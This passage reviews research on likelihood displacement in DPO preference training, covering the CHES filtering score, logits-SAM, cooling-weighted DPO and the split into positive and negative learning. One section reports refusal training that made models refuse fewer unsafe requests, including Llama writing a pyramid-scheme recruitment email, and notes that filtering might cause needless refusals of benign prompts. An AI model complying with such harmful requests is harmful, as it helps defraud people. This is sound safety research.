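CHES looks at one pair at a time, although training on one pair also affects the others. Razin and colleagues analysed this for answers of one token. Suppose a second pair, with prompt x′, prefers token v to token w. Its effect on the preferred token y+ of the first prompt x has the sign of ⟨h_x, h_x′⟩ times the coefficient

[1 if y+ = v] − [1 if y+ = w] + π(w|x) − π(v|x)

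In the models checked, the inner products between prompts were all positive, so the sign usually depends on the coefficient. The coefficient can be negative when the second pair rejects the token that the first one prefers, but also when the pairs have no token in common. For example, the first pair might prefer "Yes" while the second prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.3 and "Maybe" 0.1 after the first prompt, the coefficient is −0.2. Training on the second pair then raises the probability of "Sure" after the first prompt and lowers that of "Yes".

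*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that when training on natural language covered many pairs, the gradient from one pair influenced similar answers in others. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. A score computed from one pair cannot measure it. In the percentile experiment, each slice contained 512 pairs trained together, so the results include any such effects, and the CHES order still held. Spillover may therefore matter less than the properties of the pairs themselves, at least over 16 updates.

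### An independent test on answer quality

If high-scoring pairs cause displacement, a developer might remove them and train on the rest. Razin and colleagues left open whether this would help with general instruction following, where they suspect that displacement is often benign. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* by filtering UltraFeedback with the CHES score, keeping 90% or 50% of the pairs, and training Llama-3-8B on them with DPO. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

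| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| All pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| 50% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |

Filtering made the model worse, and removing more pairs made it worse still. The standard error for the model trained on all pairs was about 1.3 points, so the loss from removing 10% of the pairs could be partly noise, but the loss from removing half is harder to attribute to noise.

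The experiment does not contradict the percentile result, because Pang and colleagues measured answer quality, not the probability of the preferred responses. Filtering may well have reduced displacement without improving the answers. Removing half the pairs also halves the amount of training, and the comparison includes no run that dropped the same number of pairs at random. If they filtered by the raw score, they also removed mainly pairs with longer rejected responses, and the remaining pairs would teach the model to write longer answers.

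Their own measure of a pair's difficulty is the gap between the ratings a language model gave the two answers, with smaller gaps being more difficult. In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, this gap is below one point. They trained models on three subsets of 5,000 pairs each, and the models trained on larger gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute the harm from small gaps to displacement, but they support this only with the loss, accuracy and margin during training, which do not show whether the probability of the preferred answers fell.

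The gap between two answers' ratings is also a different property from the similarity of their embeddings. Pang and colleagues compared the two using a separate embedding model and found that the pairs with the largest rating gaps tended to have the closest embeddings, the opposite of what they expected. They suspect a weakness of that embedding model, whose vectors are not the hidden embeddings that CHES uses. Still, "similar" pairs are not a single category, because two answers can be close in wording, rating or embedding without being close in the others.

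Computing time is a smaller concern. Pang and colleagues report that scoring 60,000 pairs with CHES took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 40 minutes for DPO training. The score needs no gradients, but it must be computed separately for each model, because one model's hidden embeddings are a poor guide to which pairs will lower the preferred answer's probability in another.

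## Refusal training that made models refuse less

Pang and colleagues made a model worse by filtering a general dataset with the CHES score. Filtering can help more in refusal training, where displacement can do obvious harm, because a model that refuses dangerous requests less often will usually comply with them more often. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO solely to refuse unsafe requests, and both ended up refusing far fewer of them.

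### The training pairs

The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that a safe model should decline. Razin and colleagues took its 450 basic prompts, dropped 15 that lacked human-labelled answers, and kept 15% of the rest (about 65) for testing, which left about 370 for training. They chose Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests, because developers often want to make a fairly safe model safer.

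Each model generated two answers to every prompt by sampling directly from its own probabilities, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the refusal became the preferred answer. When both answers had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose the preferred one.

Training lasted one epoch, or about a dozen updates, with β = 0.1 and batches of 32 pairs. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the largest one that left the loss lower by the end of training. That rate was 50 times the one in their percentile experiment.

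The models were already cautious, so more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, and few pairs can have contained both a refusal and a harmful answer. Llama refused 74.4% of the time before training. If pairs of refusals account for at least 70 percentage points of that, mixed pairs account for at most 4.4. Only half the answers in a mixed pair are refusals, so mixed pairs make up at most about 9% of Llama's data, or roughly 30 pairs. This estimate is rough because the refusal rates come from answers sampled at a lower temperature than the training pairs.

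### The fall in refusals

On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Razin and colleagues report similar drops on the test prompts, so the models also refused less on requests they had not trained on. The test set has only 65 prompts, but a 26-point drop like Gemma's would still mean about 17 fewer refusals.

In one example, a user asks for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were refusals that differed slightly in wording and ended with the same question, "Is there something else I can help you with?" After DPO, Llama wrote the email. In their sentiment experiment, Yuan and colleagues had found that the preferred answer's probability tended to fall more when the two answers shared this kind of ending.

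The choice between two refusals is nearly arbitrary, and breaking ties at random instead of with PairRM led to similar results.

Razin and colleagues compare these pairs to training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", which can make "Yes" more likely. This comparison explains only part of the result. When they trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped in both cases. If training moved probability away from whatever kind of answer the pair contained, the non-refusal pairs should have made refusals more common.

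Refusal may be fragile enough that many kinds of training can weaken it. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that even SFT on harmless-looking data can undo it. But large updates alone don't seem to be enough, because refusals did not drop when Razin and colleagues added an SFT term to the loss and trained on the same pairs at the same learning rate.

### Three remedies

The experiments tested three remedies: adding the SFT term, replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Each run was repeated with IPO. The table gives the change in the mean log-probability of the preferred responses over the training sets, averaged over three runs.

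| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs plus SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of original pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

The runs varied most for Llama with plain DPO, where the standard deviation was 22.1.

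Adding an SFT term, −λ log π(y+|x), to the loss makes the preferred response less likely to lose probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the term adds λ‖g+‖² to the rate at which log π(y+|x) changes, which can only help the preferred response. Without it, the preferred response loses probability when ⟨g+, g−⟩ exceeds ‖g+‖². At the start of training with β = 0.1, both DPO gradients have a weight of 0.05, so the SFT term raises this threshold to 3‖g+‖² with λ = 0.1, the value they chose for Llama, and to 21‖g+‖² with λ = 1, the value they chose for Gemma. The threshold rises further as DPO separates a pair, because the DPO weight shrinks while λ stays fixed.

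Adding the SFT term stopped the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates by more. One likely reason is that the SFT term raises the probability of the preferred response in every pair, including pairs of two non-refusals, where the preferred response is itself harmful. A stronger term might also have worked better. Its weight, λ, was chosen from three values by the refusal rate on the training prompts, and the best value was the largest one tried for Gemma, and for both models with IPO.

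**Human-labelled pairs.** SORRY-Bench includes answers from varied models, and people have labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. For each prompt, Razin and colleagues picked a random refusal as the preferred response and a random non-refusal as the rejected one. DPO on these "gold" pairs made the preferred responses more likely and did not reduce refusals. Every gold pair contrasts a refusal with a non-refusal, which is the contrast the training is meant to teach, but these runs also used a learning rate five times lower, which may explain part of the result.

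Mixed pairs tended to have lower normalized CHES scores than pairs with two answers of the same kind, so filtering mostly removed the same-kind pairs, which gave the model no training in when to refuse. Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability. Since refusals became more common, the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals, which makes this displacement benign. Adding an SFT term raised the probability of the preferred responses but improved the refusal rate less than filtering did. In this experiment, the preferred response's log-probability was a poor guide to how safe the model became.

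### The cost of discarding 95% of the pairs

Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch. If the filtered run also lasted one epoch, as the stated settings imply, it made one update instead of about twelve. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose, so the choice of pairs probably mattered. Results were similar when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs (about 55), but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

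The experiment did not include a training run on 18 randomly chosen pairs. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a paper on filtering training data more generally, did include this kind of control. Its filter kept 756 of 1,000 training examples, and the paper compared training on those with training on 756 chosen at random. The filter did better than random selection on two models, by a wide margin on one of them. The comparison was needed to separate the effect of which examples the filter removed from the effect of how many it removed.

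Razin and colleagues also report no run with a simpler filter that keeps only the mixed pairs. The judge had already labelled every answer, so this filter would have needed no hidden embeddings. For Llama, it would have left at most about 30 pairs, close to the number that CHES filtering kept. Without such a run, the experiment does not show whether the CHES score adds anything to the labels. The score would be more useful for data without a label as clear as "refusal".

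Discarding most of the data would waste human judgements, but it matters less when the model writes its own pairs, because it can easily sample more. As a next step, Razin and colleagues suggest using the CHES score to choose distinct answers from a larger pool, possibly written by several models. Other researchers keep the data and change the training. Yang and colleagues say that DPO-Shift, which alters the loss, needs no change to the dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes a method for learning from pairs with small margins.

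The larger gap is that all the test prompts were unsafe, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Razin and colleagues did not try to preserve helpfulness. This makes the drop in refusals under plain DPO more striking, since the training had no competing goal, but it also means that the gains from filtering could include needless refusals. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusals of both harmful and benign prompts for models trained with SFT and with DPO. Measuring both here would have shown whether filtering also made the model refuse more benign prompts.

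### Later work on safety training

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies how much ability a model loses through safety training with DPO. The training loss includes an SFT term to keep the preferred response's probability from falling, and the paper reports that this largely worked, though the model still lost ability on some tasks. The results support using the term, but the paper did not test whether displacement would have occurred without it.

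*MCP Safety Training* (2025) trained models that can use external tools to refuse harmful requests that look harmless. Before this training, no model refused more than 25% of such requests by the strictest count. After running DPO on 4,410 pairs, the researchers turned to a different method to improve refusals further. Displacement is only one of many possible reasons for such weak results. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the counting rule, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. After DPO, the average rate was 3.83 times the strict one.

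### A difficulty for the squeezing account

Ren and Sutherland expected on-policy pairs to be safer than off-policy ones, but on SORRY-Bench the on-policy pairs caused severe displacement, while the gold pairs, which came from other models, caused none. The learning rates differed and the gold pairs had clearer contrast, which weakens the comparison, but the on-policy result is a problem even without it.

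Squeezing also doesn't easily explain the direction of the change. It moves probability toward whatever output was already most likely, which for most of these prompts was a refusal. If squeezing had dominated, these models would probably have refused more.

Razin and colleagues also objected that the positive gradient offsets the squeezing in Ren and Sutherland's classifier setting. This does not settle whether the same offset occurs on SORRY-Bench, where the answers are long and their contexts differ after the first few words.

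A defender of the squeezing account could reply that the answers were too similar. Two refusals of the same request from the same model use similar words in similar contexts, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Ren gave a similar explanation for his reinforcement learning result. This reply is plausible, but it attributes the fall to overlap, and squeezing then explains little of it.

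Another reply is that the pairs did not stay on-policy. The preferred responses lost about 50 units of log-probability, and the rejected ones must have lost even more for the loss to improve. By the end of training, both were extremely unlikely under the model, so squeezing could have been strong, but squeezing that sets in late can only deepen a fall that has already begun. Sampled answers also contain some unlikely tokens from the start. The SFT term raised the log-probability of Llama's preferred responses by 28.6 on average, and since a log-probability cannot exceed zero, their average must have started at −28.6 or lower.

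The start of the fall is hard to explain with the other accounts too. In the version with random tie-breaking, when both responses in a pair are refusals, the preferred one is chosen at random, so ‖g+‖² and ‖g−‖² are equal on average. The first-order change in log π(y+|x) is proportional to ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩, which then averages to half the mean of ‖g+ − g−‖² and is never negative on average. The preferred refusals should therefore gain probability on average in the first small step, however similar the two answers are. The fall must have developed later, once training had made the two answers different, or come from steps too large for the first-order formula.

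Large update steps are a plausible cause. Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that kept training stable and did not report refusal rates for lower ones. If the filtered run made only one update, that update lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 28 to 46 units.

The algebra of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also applies here, because both answers came from the starting model, which is normally also DPO's reference model. It implies that any large change to the model lowers the average log-probability of such answers, with or without squeezing. The algebra does not explain why the probability went to harmful answers, but it does suggest that the size of the change was part of the cause.

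## The curvature of the loss in the model's output scores

Squeezing did not explain the lost refusals well, but Luo and colleagues still treat it as the cause of falling preferred probabilities, and they use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. The original proof of squeezing covers only two labels, the one training pushes down and the most likely of the others. Luo and colleagues describe how fast every label moves, attribute the speed to the curvature of the loss, and reduce that curvature with an existing optimization method. Their models improved, but it is doubtful that less squeezing was the main reason.

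### Curvature of a softmax output

The gradient of a loss gives its slope, and the curvature is how quickly that slope changes. For the softmax classifier, the gradient with respect to the logits is the residual p − e_y, and the matrix that describes how it changes as the logits change is the Hessian:

H = diag(p) − p pᵀ

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The target label y does not appear, so the curvature depends only on the model's current prediction.

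With two labels of probability q and 1−q, the loss curves only along the direction that raises one logit and lowers the other equally. The curvature along this direction is 2q(1−q), which has its largest value, 0.5, when the labels are equally likely and falls to 0.18 when q is 0.9 and 0.02 when q is 0.99.

With more labels there are several such directions, the eigenvectors of H. A small logit step along an eigenvector changes the gradient along that same direction only, by an amount proportional to the curvature there (the eigenvalue λ). For labels A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the two directions are:

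| Direction | A | B | C | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.78 | −0.60 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Shallow | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.80 | 0.13 |

### How the residual grows

Luo and colleagues use Ren and Sutherland's classifier and split its residual into parts along the eigenvectors. For a small effective step s, training toward a label multiplies each part by 1 − sλ, where λ is that part's eigenvalue, so the residual shrinks as the model comes to fit the label. Training away from a label multiplies each part by 1 + sλ, so the residual grows. In both cases, the parts with the largest eigenvalues change fastest.

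Suppose training pushes down C with an effective step of 0.1. The residual is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and the step increases its steep part by 3.3% and its shallow part by 1.3%. B is not the target, so its entry in the residual is its probability, 0.2, which is the sum of −0.35 from the steep part and +0.55 from the shallow part. The step changes the steep contribution by −0.012 and the shallow contribution by +0.007, so B's probability falls to about 0.195. A's probability rises to about 0.718 because both parts contribute positively to its entry.

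If the two directions had the same curvature, the step would scale the whole residual by one factor, and B would gain along with A. B loses because the curvature is uneven, and in this sense the curvature produces the squeezing.

However, this result largely restates the cut-off rule for which labels rise. For a small step, each label's probability changes by s times the matching entry of H(p − e_y), and writing out that entry gives the rule. Luo and colleagues express the rule in terms of curvature, which lets us ask what a curvature-sensitive optimizer would do.

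The residual is also a poor measure of how far the preferred answer's log-probability falls. As the prediction becomes certain, the curvature approaches zero and the residual almost stops growing, but this is when each further step lowers the log-probability of the unlikely labels the most.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 to find flat regions of the loss. Each update has four steps:

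1. Compute the gradient at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original parameters and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

For a rejected label, the loss falls as the label becomes less likely, so step 2 makes the label more likely. A more likely label has a smaller residual, so the push against it is weaker. For a preferred label, step 2 makes the label less likely, so the pull toward it is stronger. SAM therefore shifts the balance between the two gradients toward the preferred answer.

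In Luo and colleagues' equations, the factor for a rejected label changes from 1 + sλ to 1 + s(λ − ρ̃λ²), where ρ̃ is ρ times the length of the feature vector, divided by the length of the residual. The correction grows with λ², so it mainly affects directions of high curvature. They treat a negative gradient as a negative learning rate, which requires a negative ρ as well. In their three-label toy problem, SAM reduced the squeezing when ρ had the right sign and made it worse when ρ had the wrong sign.

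The reduction is modest in the earlier example with label probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.039 and 0.001. One step against the last label cuts the second from 0.06 to 0.027. With a very large perturbation of ρ̃ = 0.5, the same step with SAM cuts it to 0.029.

Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the top label gains no more under SAM than under gradient descent. They also prove that the rejected label falls no faster, but only when the rejected and top labels hold nearly all the probability. If the rejected label has probability 0.001, the remaining labels must together hold less than 0.0001, but in the example they hold 0.099. The second proof therefore doesn't apply in the ordinary case of an unlikely rejected token. SAM still slows the rejected label's fall in the example, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary. Neither proof covers the other labels, one of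 which might be the preferred answer.

### Perturbing only the output layer

Ordinary SAM needs two full passes through the model for each update, which nearly doubles the training time. It also stores a perturbation as large as the model. When Luo and colleagues tried it on Pythia-2.8B, it ran out of memory even with a batch size of one.

They therefore perturb only the unembeddings, a version they call logits-SAM. This loses nothing in the classifier, because its trainable weights are all in the output layer and their curvature is the logit curvature times the squared length of the features. For a language model, the method runs the network once, saves the hidden embeddings, and calculates the gradient for the unembeddings. It then perturbs the unembeddings, recomputes the logits from the saved embeddings, and backpropagates the new loss through the whole network, so the gradient for the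 lower layers changes too.

The output layer holds 4.64% of the parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% in Mistral-7B. On a summarization run, logits-SAM added 2–3% to training time and almost nothing to peak memory.

### Gains on standard benchmarks

Luo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and on TL;DR, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They added logits-SAM to DPO and to two related methods, SLiC-HF and CPO. Language models judged the answers. The table gives win rates in percent, first without logits-SAM and then with it.

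| Test | DPO | SLiC-HF | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, against the SFT model | 70.5 → 72.3 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 66.6 → 70.2 |
| Anthropic-HH, against preferred responses | 56.4 → 60.5 | 54.7 → 62.2 | 58.2 → 59.9 |
| TL;DR, against the SFT model | 84.2 → 89.6 | 91.9 → 94.4 | 91.0 → 93.3 |
| TL;DR, against preferred responses | 34.8 → 36.6 | 31.4 → 32.8 | 39.4 → 45.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.1 → 13.9 | 8.9 → 10.6 | 9.0 → 13.3 |
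| Arena-Hard | 19.0 → 23.1 | 19.1 → 21.1 | 19.2 → 21.4 |

Every figure improved, but some of the gains are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than DPO's gain on that benchmark.

The results also depend on ρ, which Luo and colleagues tuned over three values. With DPO on Pythia, ρ = 0.0001 beat the baseline in all four comparisons. Values of 0.00001 and 0.001 each did worse than the baseline in two of the four, and 0.01 did worse in all four. Picking the best of three values will make a method look somewhat better than it is.

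### Whether less squeezing explains the gains

Luo and colleagues measured the preferred answer's probability in two runs. They trained GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. They report that in both runs SAM raised the probability of the preferred responses, slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones and kept the model's most confident responses from gaining probability, as their theory predicts. They plot these probabilities but do not give the size of the difference, and they did not track them in the Mistral runs.

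Other results of theirs suggest that the gains from logits-SAM don't come from reducing squeezing. The losses of SLiC-HF and CPO already include an SFT term for the preferred response, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments such terms were enough to raise that response's probability. If logits-SAM worked by preventing displacement, it should have helped these two methods less than DPO, but the gains were about as large.

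The perturbation is also very small. Changing the unembeddings by a total length of ρ can move the logits at any position by at most ρ times the length of the hidden embedding. The DPO experiments used ρ = 0.0001 for Pythia and a value ten times smaller for Mistral. If the hidden embedding had a length of 100, the logits for Pythia would move by at most 0.01, compared with about 0.67 in the example where SAM barely helped. Tiny corrections can build up over a long run, but this one seems unlikely to undo much squeezing.

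Better generalization is a plausible alternative explanation. On UltraFeedback, Mistral reached about the same training loss with and without logits-SAM, but logits-SAM gave lower loss and higher accuracy on unseen pairs. The trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature over all directions, was also lower at the end of training, by 11% for the parameters and 5% for the logits. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of a flatter solution. But for the softmax loss in their theory, the trace at one position is 1 − Σ_j p_j², which falls when predictions become more peaked, so the lower logit trace would suggest more squeezing. The Hessian of the full DPO loss has further terms, so the logit trace is not conclusive evidence for either interpretation.

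Researchers also disagree about what SAM does in language models. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* reports that it often makes them worse, even with twice the computing budget, because it mostly regularizes the statistics of the logits. This might lead one to expect Logits-SAM to do badly, since it perturbs only the layer that produces the logits. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes another sharpness-aware method for preference training because a sharp loss can amplify small amounts of noise in the preference data. Logits-SAM could have helped by reducing this amplification, without any change in squeezing.

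Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal training on SORRY-Bench with Gemma-2B-IT. Plain DPO did far less harm than in Razin and colleagues' run, where it had cut refusals on the training prompts to 54.8%.

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on half the pairs, filtered by CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
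| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Plain DPO refused one fewer of the 65 test prompts than the starting model, and logits-SAM refused two more, differences too small to mean much. The combined method refused ten more, and its advantage over filtering alone also appears on the training prompts. Since plain DPO lost only one refusal, preventing displacement can explain only a small part of that gain.

### "Easy negatives" in vision-language models

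Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, applied Ren and Sutherland's three-factor decomposition to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They attribute the problem to the rejected answer's residual. As training proceeds, more and more rejected answers have almost no probability left. The researchers think these "easy negatives" contribute almost nothing to the loss but still produce large, badly directed gradients.

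This description does not fit the DPO loss, because the loss −log a and the gradient's factor 1−a shrink together. They are 0.22 and 0.20 at a = 0.8, and both are about 0.01 at a = 0.99. The concern is more justified for a rejected answer that was already unlikely under the reference model. Such an answer starts at a = 0.5, where the gradient's factor is also 0.5, but the loss there is 0.69, which is not negligible.

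Their remedy, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), has two stages. The second stage multiplies the rejected answer's term in the margin by a cooling weight

w = σ( (average log-probability per token − floor) / τ )

with a default floor of −3 and τ = 1. A rejected caption that averages −1 per token keeps 88% of its weight, one at −3 keeps half and one at −6 keeps 5%. Like DPO's own weight, it is the same for every token in the answer.

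The first stage is SFT with an added penalty, λ · max(0, C − NLL), where NLL is the negative log-probability of the rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues say the penalty keeps the rejected answers from losing too much probability. But it is positive only when those answers are too likely, so it pushes their probability down. The paper's abstract instead describes light supervised training on the rejected answers, which would resemble Ren and Sutherland's SFT on both answers. The formula and the description contradict each other, so it is unclear what the first stage did.

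They tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, mainly on image captions. GPT-4o made each rejected caption by changing a small detail of the correct one. CIDEr scores a caption by its overlap with human-written captions, and MMMU is a set of questions about images from many academic subjects.

| Training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2% |
| SFT | 136.5 | 71.8% |
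| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6% |
| CW-DPO with a fixed cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6% |
| CW-DPO without the first stage | 137.6 | 71.8% |
| First stage only | 140.7 | 72.9% |

In a separate test on simple captions, plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, compared with 50–60% for CW-DPO. This is good evidence that predictions stayed flatter under CW-DPO. The results for this test don't include the log-probabilities of the preferred captions, so they don't show how those changed.

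The 2025 abstract says the cooling weight is the main source of the gains, but the table contradicts this. Fixing the weight at a constant lowers CIDEr by 1.1 points, while dropping the first stage lowers it by 5.0. The later version, *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), has the same figures, but its abstract no longer makes that claim. Moving the floor between −5 and −2 changed CIDEr by at most 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence of robustness, though it would also happen if the weight had little effect.

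One result does support their concern about easy negatives. When they stopped filtering out the easiest rejected captions, CIDEr fell by 5.2 points. But the cooling weight should already have removed nearly all of those captions' influence on training, so either it did not work as intended or the filter had some other effect.

A further experiment replaced GPT-4o's captions with ones the model itself produced by beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs. CW-DPO beat plain DPO by 5.3 points, almost the same margin as with the original captions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that beam search yields more easy negatives because its captions are simple and repetitive. But they define easy negatives as captions the model finds improbable, and the cooling weight would barely affect highly probable captions, at least early in training. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from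 the first stage.

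## Weakening or removing the push against rejected answers

Zhang and colleagues' cooling weight reduces the push against rejected answers that are already unlikely. Other researchers have weakened the push for every pair, switched it off for part of training, or rebalanced it against the pull toward the preferred answer. If the push causes the preferred answer's probability to fall, these changes should make it fall less, and they mostly do. But the resulting models are not reliably better, and a model trained without the push does worse than one trained with DPO.

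### Splitting DPO into positive and negative learning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, wrote DPO as the sum of two losses. If the weight β(1−a) counts as a constant during differentiation, the DPO loss has the same gradient as L+ + L−, where

L+ = −β(1−a) log π(y+|x)

L− = β(1−a) log π(y−|x)

They call training on L+ positive learning and training on L− negative learning. Tracking log-probabilities during a run cannot separate the two, because every step applies both. They therefore used a method they call endpoint probing, which has four steps:

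1. Train the model to the end and let it answer a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints.
2. Go back to a checkpoint saved during training and compute the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints.
3. At the same checkpoint, compute the gradients of L+ and L− on the training pairs.
4. Take the inner product of the endpoint gradient with each of them.

A positive score means that a small step on that part of the loss would make the final model's answers more likely. The two scores add up to the score of the full loss. If g_end is the gradient of an endpoint's log-probability, the score is the average over pairs and endpoints of β(1−a)⟨g_end, g+⟩ for positive learning and −β(1−a)⟨g_end, g−⟩ for negative learning. Negative learning therefore has a positive score only when the final answers' gradients tend to point away from those of the rejected answers.

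For example, consider the two-parameter model with g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (1.5, 1), ignoring the weight. If g_end is (1, −1), positive learning scores 1 and negative learning scores −0.5. If g_end is (−1, −1), positive learning scores −1 and negative learning scores 2.5. The full loss moves the model toward the endpoint in both cases, because of positive learning in the first and negative learning in the second.

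Wang and colleagues compared the score with the actual change after one plain gradient step on a copy of the model, and the two agreed almost perfectly across checkpoints. Training used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update, so the scores describe the gradients, not the exact training steps.

### What the two parts did during training

They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback after SFT, with β = 0.1. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, which they tested with Pythia, positive learning moved the model toward its final answers and negative learning showed no clear effect. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, which the models had not trained on, positive learning moved the model toward its final answers early in the run while negative learning opposed this movement, and later these effects reversed. In the Qwen run, the reversal came between steps 120 and 150, and it also appeared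 when the endpoints were random samples instead of the model's most likely answers.

The full loss scored above zero throughout, which is not surprising because training had to raise the probability of the final model's most likely answers. The reversal is more informative. Late in the run, a step toward the preferred responses would have made those answers less likely, so DPO was by then moving the model toward something other than the preferred responses. Likelihood displacement would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues did not track the probability of the preferred responses.

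They suggest that negative learning may be why DPO generalizes better than supervised training to new tasks, since it shaped the answers to unfamiliar prompts. The probe cannot establish this, because an endpoint is whatever the final model writes, and moving toward it need not be an improvement.

The results also bear on the squeezing effect, which describes a single update. Wang and colleagues tested negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for removing unwanted knowledge that trains only against given answers. On two small Llama 3.2 models, NPO updates moved the model toward the model's final answers at every checkpoint they probed. Negative updates alone can therefore push a model in a consistent direction over a run, as repeated squeezing would. In DPO, which also trains toward preferred answers, this happened only late in training and only on unfamiliar prompts.

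In a single run of online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current model before each update, the same reversal appeared at around the same steps. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that also train on the model's own samples, negative learning opposed the final answers at nearly every stage. The form of the loss seems to matter more here than whether the answers are on-policy.

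### Removing one part at a time

A negative score does not show whether that part of the loss harms the model or usefully restrains it. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each part during the phase when its score was negative. In one experiment, they trained the SFT model on L+ alone, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. In the other, they trained with standard DPO up to step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, then continued on L− alone. They did not rescale the remaining part.

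GPT-5.5 judged each model's answers to the AlpacaEval questions against the SFT model's. Both removals lowered the win rate, which was 72.14% for standard DPO with Qwen3-1.7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that each part usefully restrains training while the other part drives it.

When the rejected gradient is removed early, the first-order change in log π(y+|x) is proportional to ‖g+‖², so each pair's own update can only raise the probability of its preferred response. The model still won fewer comparisons than standard DPO. Training on L+ alone is close to SFT on the preferred responses, so this result mostly repeats Tajwar and colleagues' finding that DPO beats such training even when it lowers the preferred responses' probability.

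Removing the preferred gradient late in training is the opposite case. The change in the preferred response's probability is then proportional to −⟨g+, g−⟩, so the probability falls whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product. The lower win rate is consistent with displacement doing harm, but removing the gradient also ended all direct training toward good answers.

### Switching from one part to the other

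The same group then built a training schedule on these findings, which they call controlled DPO (cDPO):

L = 2(1−λ_t) L+ + 2λ_t L−

The weight λ_t is zero until step t1, then rises linearly to one at step t2 and stays there. So training starts with positive learning only, passes through ordinary DPO at λ_t = 1/2, and ends with negative learning only. The chosen values of t1 and t2 were 100 and 200 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 20 and 60 for Llama3-8B.

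The schedule beat DPO on all three models tested. Several alternative schedules also beat DPO. Their win rates were 83.56% to 87.91% on Qwen3-1.7B, where DPO's was 72.14%, and 69.54% to 77.52% on Llama3-8B, where DPO's was 67.10%.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the removal experiments. For Qwen, cDPO drops negative learning for the first 100 steps and positive learning from step 200, which is nearly what the two removal experiments did separately. The most likely explanation is that the model in the early-removal experiment had not yet received any negative learning when its win rate was measured. The low win rate shows that the model needs negative learning at some point, but not that it needs it early.

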